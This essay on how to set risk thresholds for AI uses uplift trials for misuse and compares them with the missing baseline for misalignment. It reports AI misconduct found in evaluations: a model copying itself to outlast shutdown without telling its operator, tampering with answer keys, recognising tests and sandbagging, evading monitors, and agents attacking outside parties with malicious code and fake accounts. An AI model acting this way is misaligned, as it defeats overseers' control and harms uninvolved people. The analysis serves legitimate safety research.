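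Anthropic could read many of the conversations, so the cases are good evidence of use. But they are poor evidence of how common such use is, because the company chose them as notable examples and could not include anyone who successfully concealed their work. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that keeps no record of what its customers write. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

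Intent is harder to establish, since the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official reports. That looks suspicious, but scientists also hide details from competitors. Even a sincere user may be wrong about the purpose of the work. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

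The reports contain only fragmentary evidence of what these scientists would have done without Claude. The most direct is from the chikungunya case, where the platform's developer set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. If the baseline includes other companies' AI, Claude's contribution to those requests was at most the difference between the two models. If the baseline excludes such systems, as it does under SB 53, the competitor's model counts as part of the risk.

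In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited, mainly "clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". It based this on the conversations and the known limits of the two models, and did not compare the project with how it would have gone unaided. Although Anthropic was assessing its own product, the judgement is plausible because the researcher worked in a credible institution whose scientists probably had virus samples, and the researcher could presumably have continued without a chatbot.

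The record of the hour Claude spent on the grant application reveals little about what would have happened without Claude. It would be the same whether Claude saved the applicant a month of writing or made possible a project that the applicant would otherwise have abandoned after missing the deadline.

Anthropic takes the five cases to show that researchers linked to states of concern routinely get around its controls. The evidence supports that conclusion but little more, and Anthropic does not present the cases as a sign that an attack aided by Claude is close. The cases have little bearing on thresholds for novices, because all the users were trained scientists. The two toxin projects passed through the filters largely because the company had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons.

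For cyberattacks, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm occurred with AI than would have occurred without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours. The company says campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That comparison provides a baseline, but criminals' other tools have also improved since then, so it can't isolate the effect of AI.

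### What one case can reveal

Nobody can observe the same attacker with and without a model, so a trial gives only an average over a group. In the four-stage example, the model quadrupled the chance of success. This means that three out of every four attackers who succeeded with the model needed it and the fourth would have succeeded anyway, but nobody can tell from the trial data which attackers needed it.

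A regulator assessing a model before release does not need to identify a particular attacker. A rule on release affects everyone who might use the model, so the regulator can rely on the average effect. After an attack, a court must consider one attacker, and the average gives only a starting estimate of 75% for the probability that the model made the difference. Facts about the attacker can change that estimate. A trained biologist who already had an 80% chance of planning the attack correctly would have gained nothing from a model that raises novices to 80%, so the probability for that person is zero, whatever the average result of the uplift trial.

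The best evidence about an individual attacker would be a record of where they got stuck. Suppose an attacker's notebook describes three months of failed experiments, a chatbot's correction, and success the next day. A court could reasonably infer that the correction mattered. But without the chatbot, the attacker might have found the same advice on a forum a week later, and the court would have to decide whether a week's delay counts as preventing the attack.

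### Proof of cause after an attack

A plaintiff suing a developer over a biological attack might first have to prove that an attack occurred. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be difficult to distinguish from a natural outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), recommends that the United States build the capacity to determine quickly whether a biological event is natural, accidental or deliberate.

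The plaintiff would then have to identify the model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a developer who runs a model on its own servers can keep records of its use, but there may be no record of what an attacker did with a downloaded copy. The causation requirement therefore gives developers a reason to release models openly, which carries more risk of misuse. Negligence law, which makes developers liable only for failing to take reasonable care, also gives them some reason not to, because a court may find that the open release was itself careless.

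Negligence also requires a second comparison, which uplift trials don't make. The plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness made the difference, not just that the attacker needed the model. The baseline is therefore the same model as a careful developer would have released it, or no release at all if a careful developer would have withheld it. Suppose the chance of success is 0.05% without the model, 0.1% with a properly safeguarded version and 0.2% with the version the developer released. The released version accounts for 75% of successes when compared with no model, but exactly 50% when compared with the safeguarded version. Because 50% falls just short of "more likely than not", the developer could win the case despite losing on the first comparison.

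Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, doubts that such gaps in proof would always defeat a claim, because American courts often relax the rules when strict proof would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, courts may presume that an injured person would have heeded a warning that the manufacturer failed to give. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further by letting juries infer that negligence caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to a model that may have enabled a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The plaintiff would probably need less evidence of causation if the evidence of carelessness were stronger.

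Under that approach, an uplift trial could be important evidence in court. If a developer released a model without protections after its own study found that the unprotected version quadrupled the success rate, the study would help prove both that the release was careless and that it raised the risk of this particular kind of attack. The jury could still reject the inference, for instance if the attacker was an expert who hardly used the model.

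Causation alone would not make a developer liable, and Ramakrishnan argues that it shouldn't. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and steals money. The model is a but-for cause of the theft, as a good teacher would be if a student did the same, but he thinks virtually no court would hold the developer liable without some fault. He also rejects the opposite view, that developers should never be liable for misuse. Large uplift is therefore a reason to ask what precautions the developer took, and a court could find that ordinary precautions were enough.

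Using uplift trials as evidence in court could discourage companies from running them. A trial that finds uplift gives plaintiffs evidence of causation and shows that the company knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of governing AI through lawsuits, and concludes that regulators or neutral experts must be able to check that developers investigate their models' risks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend combining mandatory safety requirements with incentives that include liability safe harbors, which protect organizations that meet conditions such as independent audits and rigorous attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour in testing. Such protection would reduce the legal risk to a company of discovering uplift. It could also leave victims without compensation, even if they could prove that the model made the attack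 possible, unless Congress limited the protection or paid them from another source.

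## Why misalignment has no control group

An uplift trial depends on withholding the model from some of the people who attempt a task. If the harmful act starts with the model itself, there is nobody to withhold it from. The argument that counterfactual uplift cannot measure misalignment runs as follows:

1. In misuse, a person supplies the aim and can pursue it with or without the model.
2. In misalignment, the model supplies both the aim and the act, so removing the model removes the act.
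3. The rate of harm without the model is therefore zero. This follows from the definition of misalignment, so nobody needs an experiment to establish it.
4. Subtracting zero leaves the model's own rate of misconduct, and the subtraction gives no guidance on how high a rate is too high.

### Where the zero comes from

An operator usually gives an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, a legitimate job, and the agent may misbehave in order to finish it. In one test by Reflection, the company's open-weight model Beam began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could complete the job Beam had been assigned. The operator wanted the job done but had not authorised the copy. Without Beam, that copying would not have happened, so the "without" rate is still zero even though the operator supplied the job.

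Whether the rate of harm without AI is zero depends on how one describes the harm. If the harm is "an AI agent moves money out of a company's account without permission", it can't happen without an AI agent. If the harm is "money leaves the account without permission", human employees cause it too, and a company that replaced clerks with agents could compare the two rates. The argument is therefore stronger for things that only a model can do, such as evading its own developer's control, than for ordinary theft, sabotage and deleted files.

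Where the baseline really is zero, neither the ratio nor the difference, the two usual measures, works properly. Suppose one agent switches off its monitoring in 3 of every 1,000 long tasks, and another does so in 3 of every million. A rule based on doubling the baseline would require dividing by zero. If a regulator followed Vaccaro and colleagues and treated the ratio as infinite, both agents would break the rule, and so would any agent that had misbehaved even once. A rule based on adding five percentage points would permit both. With a zero baseline, the difference equals the agent's own rate of misbehavior, so this rule is just an absolute limit on that rate.

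SB 53's exclusion for public information does not exclude the risk from an agent's unauthorized actions. Even if an agent copies itself by running a script that anyone can download, the risk comes from the agent running it without permission.

In weapons cases, the baseline also gives regulators an idea of what society already tolerates. If 2% of novices can complete some step with a search engine, and no government has shut down search engines, a regulator can treat a 2.1% success rate with AI help as unremarkable and a 10% rate as alarming. Regulators have no comparable tolerated rate for AI agents switching off their own monitoring.

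But the last step of the argument is weaker than it seems, because subtracting a baseline doesn't set the threshold for misuse either. A baseline gives weapons rules a starting point and a scale, but someone still has to choose the limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that most of 12 developers used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers have no shared baseline.

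### Harms that nobody can list in advance

A trial also needs a harm to measure. For biological weapons, researchers can list the stages of an attack and choose a safe stand-in, as Active Site did with its harmless virus. For loss of control, Meta states in its framework that many of the possible catastrophes "may not be reasonably foreseeable", so it lists ways people could lose the means of control. It assumes that an AI system beyond control would at some point stop performing as intended, and that catastrophe would eventually follow. With this assumption, Meta does not have to describe the catastrophe, but it also cannot rank losses of control by the damage they would do.

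Anthropic has tried to estimate "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned conduct by its AI models, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the company's risk model. If none of that harm would occur without the AI models, the total equals the difference between the harm with and without them, as in the zero-baseline argument. Anthropic describes eight pathways to such harm and counts harm by any other route separately. It can gather evidence about the eight pathways, but it can only guess how much harm would come by other routes.

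Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" in law and research and found no agreement, so it is unclear which events to count. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment backed by many governments, covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control. The EU code of practice does not require that. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition, which includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words after a user asks for 200. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to stop. The mildest is a "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, and the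 most severe is human extinction.

Weapons researchers also rely on stand-ins, because they can't observe a real attack. But a person who produces a harmless virus has carried out many of the physical steps needed to produce a harmful one. Watching a model disable a simulated monitor tells researchers much less about whether people could regain control afterwards. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) that researchers can fully observe loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to repair.

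### The same model at different companies

In an uplift trial, everybody receives the same instructions, so motive is the same in both groups and doesn't affect the comparison. A study of misalignment has to measure motive, or at least disposition, but the risk also depends on how the agent is deployed. Suppose an agent tries to bypass a restriction in 1% of the tasks where it has the chance, and half of those attempts would work. If the company's monitoring misses one attempt in ten, 5 tasks in 10,000 end in an undetected breach. If the monitoring misses half, 25 do. If the company never connects the agent to the restricted system, none do. A limit of 10 in 10,000 would therefore allow the same model at one company and forbid it at another.

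METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals with this by assessing companies instead of individual models. It sorts the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). For the report, METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR reached this serious finding without a control group, but "plausibly" does not give a regulator a rate to compare with a limit.

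Others look mainly at the organisation around the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control inside a company as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, a company could lose control because its review process was too slow, even if its model was no worse than anyone else's. Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on where a company uses a model, what the model can access and what it has permission to do, because researchers don't yet understand how a model's capabilities and dispositions lead to loss of control.

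The risk of misuse also depends on safeguards and on how many people want to attack. But attackers have their motives whether or not the model exists, so researchers can measure the model's contribution first and account for the other factors later. For misalignment, they have to assess all these factors together.

Huang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to do so. They gave 13 models 29 tests of misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three results into one score, so a very low value on any factor pulls the whole score down. They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and another model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it. The score correlated strongly with the failure rate (r = 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Capability alone did not explain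 the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, mainly because it was better at evading the monitor.

Because the study covered only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual models and scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. The researchers built each scenario from the same kinds of behaviour that the score measures, so part of the correlation reflects the similarity between the two sets of tests. The score is useful for ranking models and finding their weak points, but it has no natural cut-off. The study does not identify a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, because no model has yet caused the event that the score is meant to predict.

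### When a model recognises the test

A control group also helps cancel errors that affect everyone in a trial. If people in an uplift trial work harder because staff are watching, both groups do so, and much of the effect disappears when one group's results are subtracted from the other's. A misalignment test has no second group, so if a model behaves differently in the test than in real use, the full difference remains in the result.

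One likely source of such a gap is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks some rule in 5% of real cases. In 100 tests, it recognises 80 as tests and follows the rule in all of those. The other 20 produce one violation on average, so the measured rate is 1%. Researchers can discard the runs in which the agent mentions being tested. If it does so in 40 of the 80, they are left with 60 runs and one violation, a rate of 1.7%. That is still a third of the true rate, and discarding runs would not help at all if the agent never mentioned being tested.

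Reflection checked how often Beam mentioned being tested. Except in tests that tried to trick Beam into ignoring its rules, the rate was about the same in the company's safety tests as on ordinary users' prompts. It was also well below the rate for Inkling, Thinking Machines' open model. This is mildly reassuring, though Reflection acknowledges that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

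OpenAI's voluntary framework addresses a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The framework directs staff either to find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. This rule is sensible for capability, where the cautious assumption is that the model can do more than its score suggests. It doesn't transfer well to disposition, because the cautious assumption there would be that the model will misbehave whenever it gets the chance, and the test would be of no use to anyone who assumed that.

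### Two standards in the Beam report

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" largely by comparing the model with 12 other open-weight models. It gave the same rating for loss of control, but on the ground that there was no "material erosion" of three properties:

- monitorability, or whether people can check afterwards what the model did;
- evaluability, or whether tests before release show how it will behave;
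- controllability, or whether people can step in and change what it does.

"Erosion" implies an earlier, better level, but Reflection doesn't state one. Where it needed a reference point, it used another model. For example, it compared Beam's monitorability with that of GLM-5.3-Flash and found the two similar on several tasks. On a test of deference, in which a model uses a planted answer because an authority supposedly endorsed it, Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.5 to 0.6. The score is higher when a monitor catches the behaviour without raising false alarms.

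Some of these monitorability tests had a control condition. Reflection gave the model the same question with and without a temptation, such as a leaked answer, sampled 30 responses to each version, and checked whether a monitor could tell when the temptation had changed the model's behaviour. This control condition removes the temptation but keeps the model, whereas the control condition in an uplift trial removes the model. The tests can show what triggers misconduct and whether a monitor detects it, but they can't measure the rate of harm without Beam.

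Reflection ran 20 automated audits in each of 16 scenarios to measure how often Beam would weaken a control over itself. Each scenario gave Beam a task and an opportunity to interfere with a control that the task didn't require it to touch. Another AI model simulated the tools and graded the record of each audit from 1 to 10. A grade of 7 or more meant that Beam had attempted or carried out a clear violation. Reflection excluded any audit in which the grading model judged that Beam had recognised the test or had never reached the point of deciding whether to interfere.

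| Behaviour | Scenarios | Example | Share of audits with a clear violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | 3 | Disabling a scheduled shutdown | 0% |
| Persisting without permission | 3 | Copying itself outside the organisation | About 30% |
| Tampering with an evaluation | 4 | Reading a protected answer key | About 10% |
| Undermining oversight | 6 | Switching off the logging of its own actions | 0% |

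Reflection describes these rates as low, but the 30% in the second row is an average over three scenarios, and every violation came from the one in which Beam copied itself to finish a job before a permanent shutdown. Each scenario had 20 audits, so 30% of the total is 18 audits. If Reflection dropped few audits, Beam committed the violation in roughly nine of every ten audits of that scenario. It usually acknowledged beforehand that the copying was not allowed, and it never told the operator.

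Reflection points out that Beam's stated reason was to finish the task, not to preserve itself. Knowing this may help engineers correct the behaviour, but it matters less to an operator who wants the system off, because the copy is just as hard to shut down whatever the reason. In the evaluation-tampering scenarios, Beam read the answer key only after working out its own answers and did not change them, which seems less serious.

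The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. If Beam resisted shutdown in 2% of such cases, 60 audits would still find no violations about 30% of the time, and the audits cover only three situations. Comparing Beam with other models wouldn't resolve this, because a model can look safer than another by being less attentive. Several of the other models scored zero on the copying scenario without noticing that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

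Reflection accepts that the audits measure how often Beam takes an opportunity, not whether it could defeat real controls. To get evidence from outside a simulation, it is running a study in which Beam manages a vending business in Reflection's New York office. Andon Labs, a testing company, enforces spending caps and requires human approval for bank transfers. In its final rating, Reflection also considered "real-world oversight within which the model is operated". That is an odd thing for it to rely on, because Beam is an open-weight model and anyone who downloads it decides how much oversight it gets.

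### OpenAI's criteria and tiers

OpenAI's voluntary framework of April 2025 lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it, which means testing each major model for it and preparing safeguards:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a route from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm;
- severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
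- net new: the outcome is not achievable at that scale or cost, or by that kind of attacker, with existing tools such as those of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it is under way.

Biological and chemical weapons met all five criteria. OpenAI left four topics related to misalignment as "research categories": working for long periods without human direction, sandbagging, replicating and surviving independently, and undermining safeguards. The "net new" test is very unlikely to have excluded them. A model can't undermine its own safeguards in a world without that model, so such a risk passes automatically. The test removes weapons harms that people could already cause without AI, but it removes almost no misalignment risks.

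The difficulty was measurement. OpenAI says that research categories either need more work before they can be measured rigorously, or cause no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. It adds that its threat models for autonomy and replication were not yet mature enough. But the lack of a baseline can't fully explain why a risk is a research category, because nuclear and radiological weapons are also research categories, and OpenAI defines that risk in terms of counterfactual help. OpenAI did track AI self-improvement, which could threaten human control, and it could use its own researchers' work in 2024 as a comparison.

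OpenAI partly makes up for the missing thresholds by using those it set for other capabilities. One possible response to long-range autonomy listed in its framework is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model has "High" capability in any tracked category. A model that gives novices enough help with biology to be rated "High" could therefore trigger precautions against its own misconduct. This is a reasonable stopgap, since a model that knows how to make a weapon would be more dangerous if it misbehaved. But it would miss a model that was good at deceiving its operators but poor at biology and hacking.

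The company's later legal framework had to cover loss of control, because SB 53 and the EU code do. OpenAI wrote three tiers for it. In the weapons tiers, it compares the model with search engines and the tools of 2021. The loss-of-control tiers instead describe what the model can do:

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
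| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion or rule it out |

OpenAI uses human experts here as a measure of skill. It does not ask how often they would evade their employer's controls, so the comparison gives no baseline for harm. A model that belongs in the highest tier could evade monitoring so well that testers might place it in a lower one. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

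### Meta's tests and Anthropic's wording

Meta sets its weapons thresholds by uplift, and its glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group. For loss of control, it asks whether people could lose the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in operation. Meta first checks whether the model can, for example, consistently complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least two hours, or carry out a hidden side task without spoiling its main one. If it can, Meta gives it harder and more realistic tests, including whether it can identify a monitoring system and get round it undetected. Meta treats a model as having that ability unless the company can rule it out with reasonable confidence.

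Meta goes further than OpenAI by giving example limits for disposition. Once a model reaches certain capabilities, it should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned conduct by AI agents. A company can therefore set a numerical limit without a control group. But Meta doesn't explain why it chose 50% rather than 5%, and 50% seems high for a test of harmful conduct. The test scenarios may be so contrived that the rate in real use would be far lower, but nobody knows how to convert one rate into the other.

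Anthropic has mostly described misalignment risk in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that its models' misaligned actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". They noted that the company's policy had until then come into force mainly to address human misuse. In 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". This comparison gives the direction of change but not its size, so successive judgements could stay at "very low" while the risk rose many times over.

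Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They called mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". The median score for these mitigations was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. For safeguards against misuse, three companies reached 40% and none fell below 10%. They also found that xAI set a tolerance for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to attach criteria for acceptable risk to its misalignment thresholds because they were "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

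The study scored written commitments, not what companies do, and the scoring involved judgement. It also predates Meta's 2026 revision. The low scores fit the argument that misalignment is harder to write rules for, but they don't prove that the missing baseline is the cause. Nobody yet has a reliable method of making a very capable model safe, so these parts of a framework would be thin even with a good baseline.

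### The case for a zero baseline

A zero baseline makes causation easier to prove in court. After a biological attack, a plaintiff has to show that the attacker would have failed without the chatbot, and a defendant can reply that a library or a rival's model would have helped just as much. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records against its instructions, its act is plainly a but-for cause of the loss, and nobody needs to ask what a determined attacker would have done instead.

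This makes causation easier to prove, but it can still be disputed. The plaintiff must show that the agent acted against its instructions, rather than following those of a careless employee or false ones planted by an intruder. The hospital may also have given the agent unnecessary permissions, which would be another but-for cause. Negligence law compares the developer with a careful one, whose agent might still delete records occasionally, so the baseline risk is rarely zero. Most importantly, attribution concerns harm that has already happened, whereas a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know how likely the harm is and what likelihood is acceptable.

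Lawmakers have also shown they can do without a baseline. SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases of deception and loss of control, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. Criminal law works similarly, since a court trying a theft does not ask how many thefts would have occurred without the defendant. OpenAI's legal framework takes this approach when it treats conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if conducted by a human" as loss of control.

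So a law can attach duties to an event without measuring uplift, as long as it defines the event. Centuries of cases have defined theft, but definitions of loss of control range from a disobeyed instruction to the end of humanity. Stix and colleagues warn that this vagueness could produce false alarms over minor failures and make real warning signs harder to recognise. A duty to report an event also does not settle how much risk of that event a developer may accept beforehand.

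The most promising reply to the claim that a threshold needs an uplift-style comparison comes from engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts AI developers with mature safety-critical industries, which check systems against acceptability criteria set in advance. A regulator could likewise set a maximum yearly probability for a given loss of control, which would require no control group. This approach doesn't determine what the maximum should be, and Stelling and colleagues found no developer that expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. It would also be hard to check whether a model met the limit. Aviation regulators have decades of flight and accident records, whereas an AI developer would have to rely largely on simulations that the model might recognise.

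## Comparisons proposed for misalignment

A group without the model can't serve as a control for misalignment, because removing the model also removes the misconduct. Researchers can instead keep the task the same and change who does it, which model does it, or what the model knows while doing it. Developers also use the past rate of AI progress as a baseline in thresholds for the automation of AI research. To serve the same purpose as an uplift trial, each comparison needs two things to compare, a harm to measure, and a limit on how large the difference can be.

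### A human in the same job

SB 53 already applies a human standard, because it covers unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a human did it. The test classifies acts but does not set an acceptable rate for them. A regulator could extend it by comparing how often AI agents steal, destroy records or break into other people's systems with how often employees do so, given the same duties, access and chance of getting away with it. The human baseline would be above zero. A company that already tolerates a little theft by its clerks, and insures against it, could use that level as an obvious first limit for the agents that replace them.

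An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of what such a study would involve. The UK's AISI was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge, with live internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project of someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure them to accept it. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

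Professional security testers do similar work, normally under rules about which systems they may attack. Researchers could give them the same challenge, the same string of failed attempts and a simulated internet, and count how many attacked an outside party's system. But if professionals rarely do this, the study would have to be large. To be 95% confident that the human rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 trials with no violations, and each trial might take a skilled person days.

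The researchers would also have to decide what the hypothetical human believes. Theft normally requires a dishonest state of mind, and in the July incident Mythos 5 reasoned that its target was a simulated character. A person who honestly believed that might have committed no crime, but a person who ignored plain evidence that the target was real might have committed one. SB 53 does not specify whether the hypothetical human shares the model's stated beliefs.

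Even with a well-measured human rate, a fair comparison with agents has to account for the amount of work, because agents can do far more of it. Suppose clerks divert 1 in 50,000 payments and handle 100,000 a year, so they commit two thefts a year. Agents that divert only 1 in 100,000 but handle two million payments a year would commit 20. If the company has only 100,000 payments to make, the agents would commit one theft a year, half as many as the clerks.

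Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 employees receive the same fraudulent instruction, and each independently has a 1% chance of obeying it. About ten will obey, and more than 20 will do so less than once in 500 such episodes. If 1,000 copies of a model have the same 1% chance but all respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none obeys and a 1% chance that all do. The average is ten in both cases, but SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply to a single incident, so failures that happen together matter much more. Real copies fall between these two cases, since they work on different tasks and can respond differently even to the same task.

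Speed causes a similar problem. If a company audits its payments every night, a clerk who diverts one payment a day can divert only one before the audit, whereas an agent might divert thousands. On the other hand, a developer can correct every copy of a model at once, which no employer can do with a workforce.

Comparison with humans becomes impossible as the conduct becomes more peculiar to AI. A regulator could at least ask how often employees switch off activity logs, but there is no human baseline for an AI copying itself to another computer, because employees can't copy themselves.

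### An earlier or rival model

Comparing models with one another is much easier, because researchers can give each model the same opportunity hundreds of times. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports such a comparison for AISI, using 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when models held back, analysed their written reasoning to see why.

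| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
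| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates are better for ranking models than for predicting how they will behave in use. In the original test on the live internet, Mythos 5 took some kind of unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the simulations, it reached the last stage of an attack almost three times as often.

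GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead. OpenAI's later models in the table went ahead in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain the increase. A low rate can therefore mean that a model was unwilling or unable to attack, and comparing versions doesn't separate the two.

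Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to between 0% and 1% for the three later ones. The researchers could not confidently attribute this fall to better alignment, because the later models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that they were in an alignment test. But recognition could explain the whole fall only if it were nearly complete. If a model attacked in 60% of the runs that it took for ordinary work, and in none that it recognised as a test, it would have to recognise 199 runs in 200 to score 0.3%. Some of the improvement is therefore probably genuine. How much is unclear, because models don't always mention their suspicions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it about the purpose of the challenge, it identified one 45% of the time.

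A rise between versions is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because models that recognise an alignment test usually behave better. But a model that recognises a simulation can behave worse if it concludes that nobody will get hurt. UK AISI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attempts supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding is harder to interpret because Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. Recognising the simulation doesn't excuse the attacks, however. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes runs in which Astra considered the limits of its task and then treated attacks on outsiders as permitted, which was wrong even inside the simulation.

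The result of a version comparison also depends on the test. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in its own behavioural tests, but in AISI's scenarios their rates were 60% and 8% respectively. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more room. Even so, a rule allowing the release of any model that behaved about as well as its predecessor would have cleared Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests and blocked it on AISI's.

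One kind of misconduct can become less common in a newer model while another becomes more common. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but that it continued sabotage that was already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6. To judge whether the newer model was better overall, a regulator would have to decide how much each behaviour matters.

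A better-behaved model can also carry more risk if people trust it with more. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but judged the overall risk to be higher than for earlier models, noting that it was significantly more capable and worked more autonomously. If a new version misbehaves half as often per task but does three times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by half.

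Developers nevertheless rely on this kind of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic draws partly on experience with its earlier models to argue that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in its newer ones. It lists as a limitation that the relevant tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". AISI's results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 suggest that this limitation is serious.

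Another defect of comparing a model with its rivals is that the whole group may be unacceptable. A model that attacked outsiders in 4% of AISI's runs would be at the median of the eight models in the table, and the developer of one that did so in 32% could point to a competitor at 60%. A security firm probably would not keep an employee who attacked a stranger in one assignment out of 25, but a model with that rate would meet the standard of "no worse than others". As with the moving baseline for weapons uplift, a model with a higher rate would also meet it if the other models got worse.

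### The same model under changed conditions

To find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger, Järviniemi and colleagues compared it with itself. Their main question was whether the model had made an honest mistake about who was real. If it had, correct information should have stopped it. They tested this in five steps:

1. They took the record of the original run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary, as the software for long tasks normally does.
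2. They removed wording from the summary that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
3. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.
4. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with another AI model simulating the results of its actions. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.
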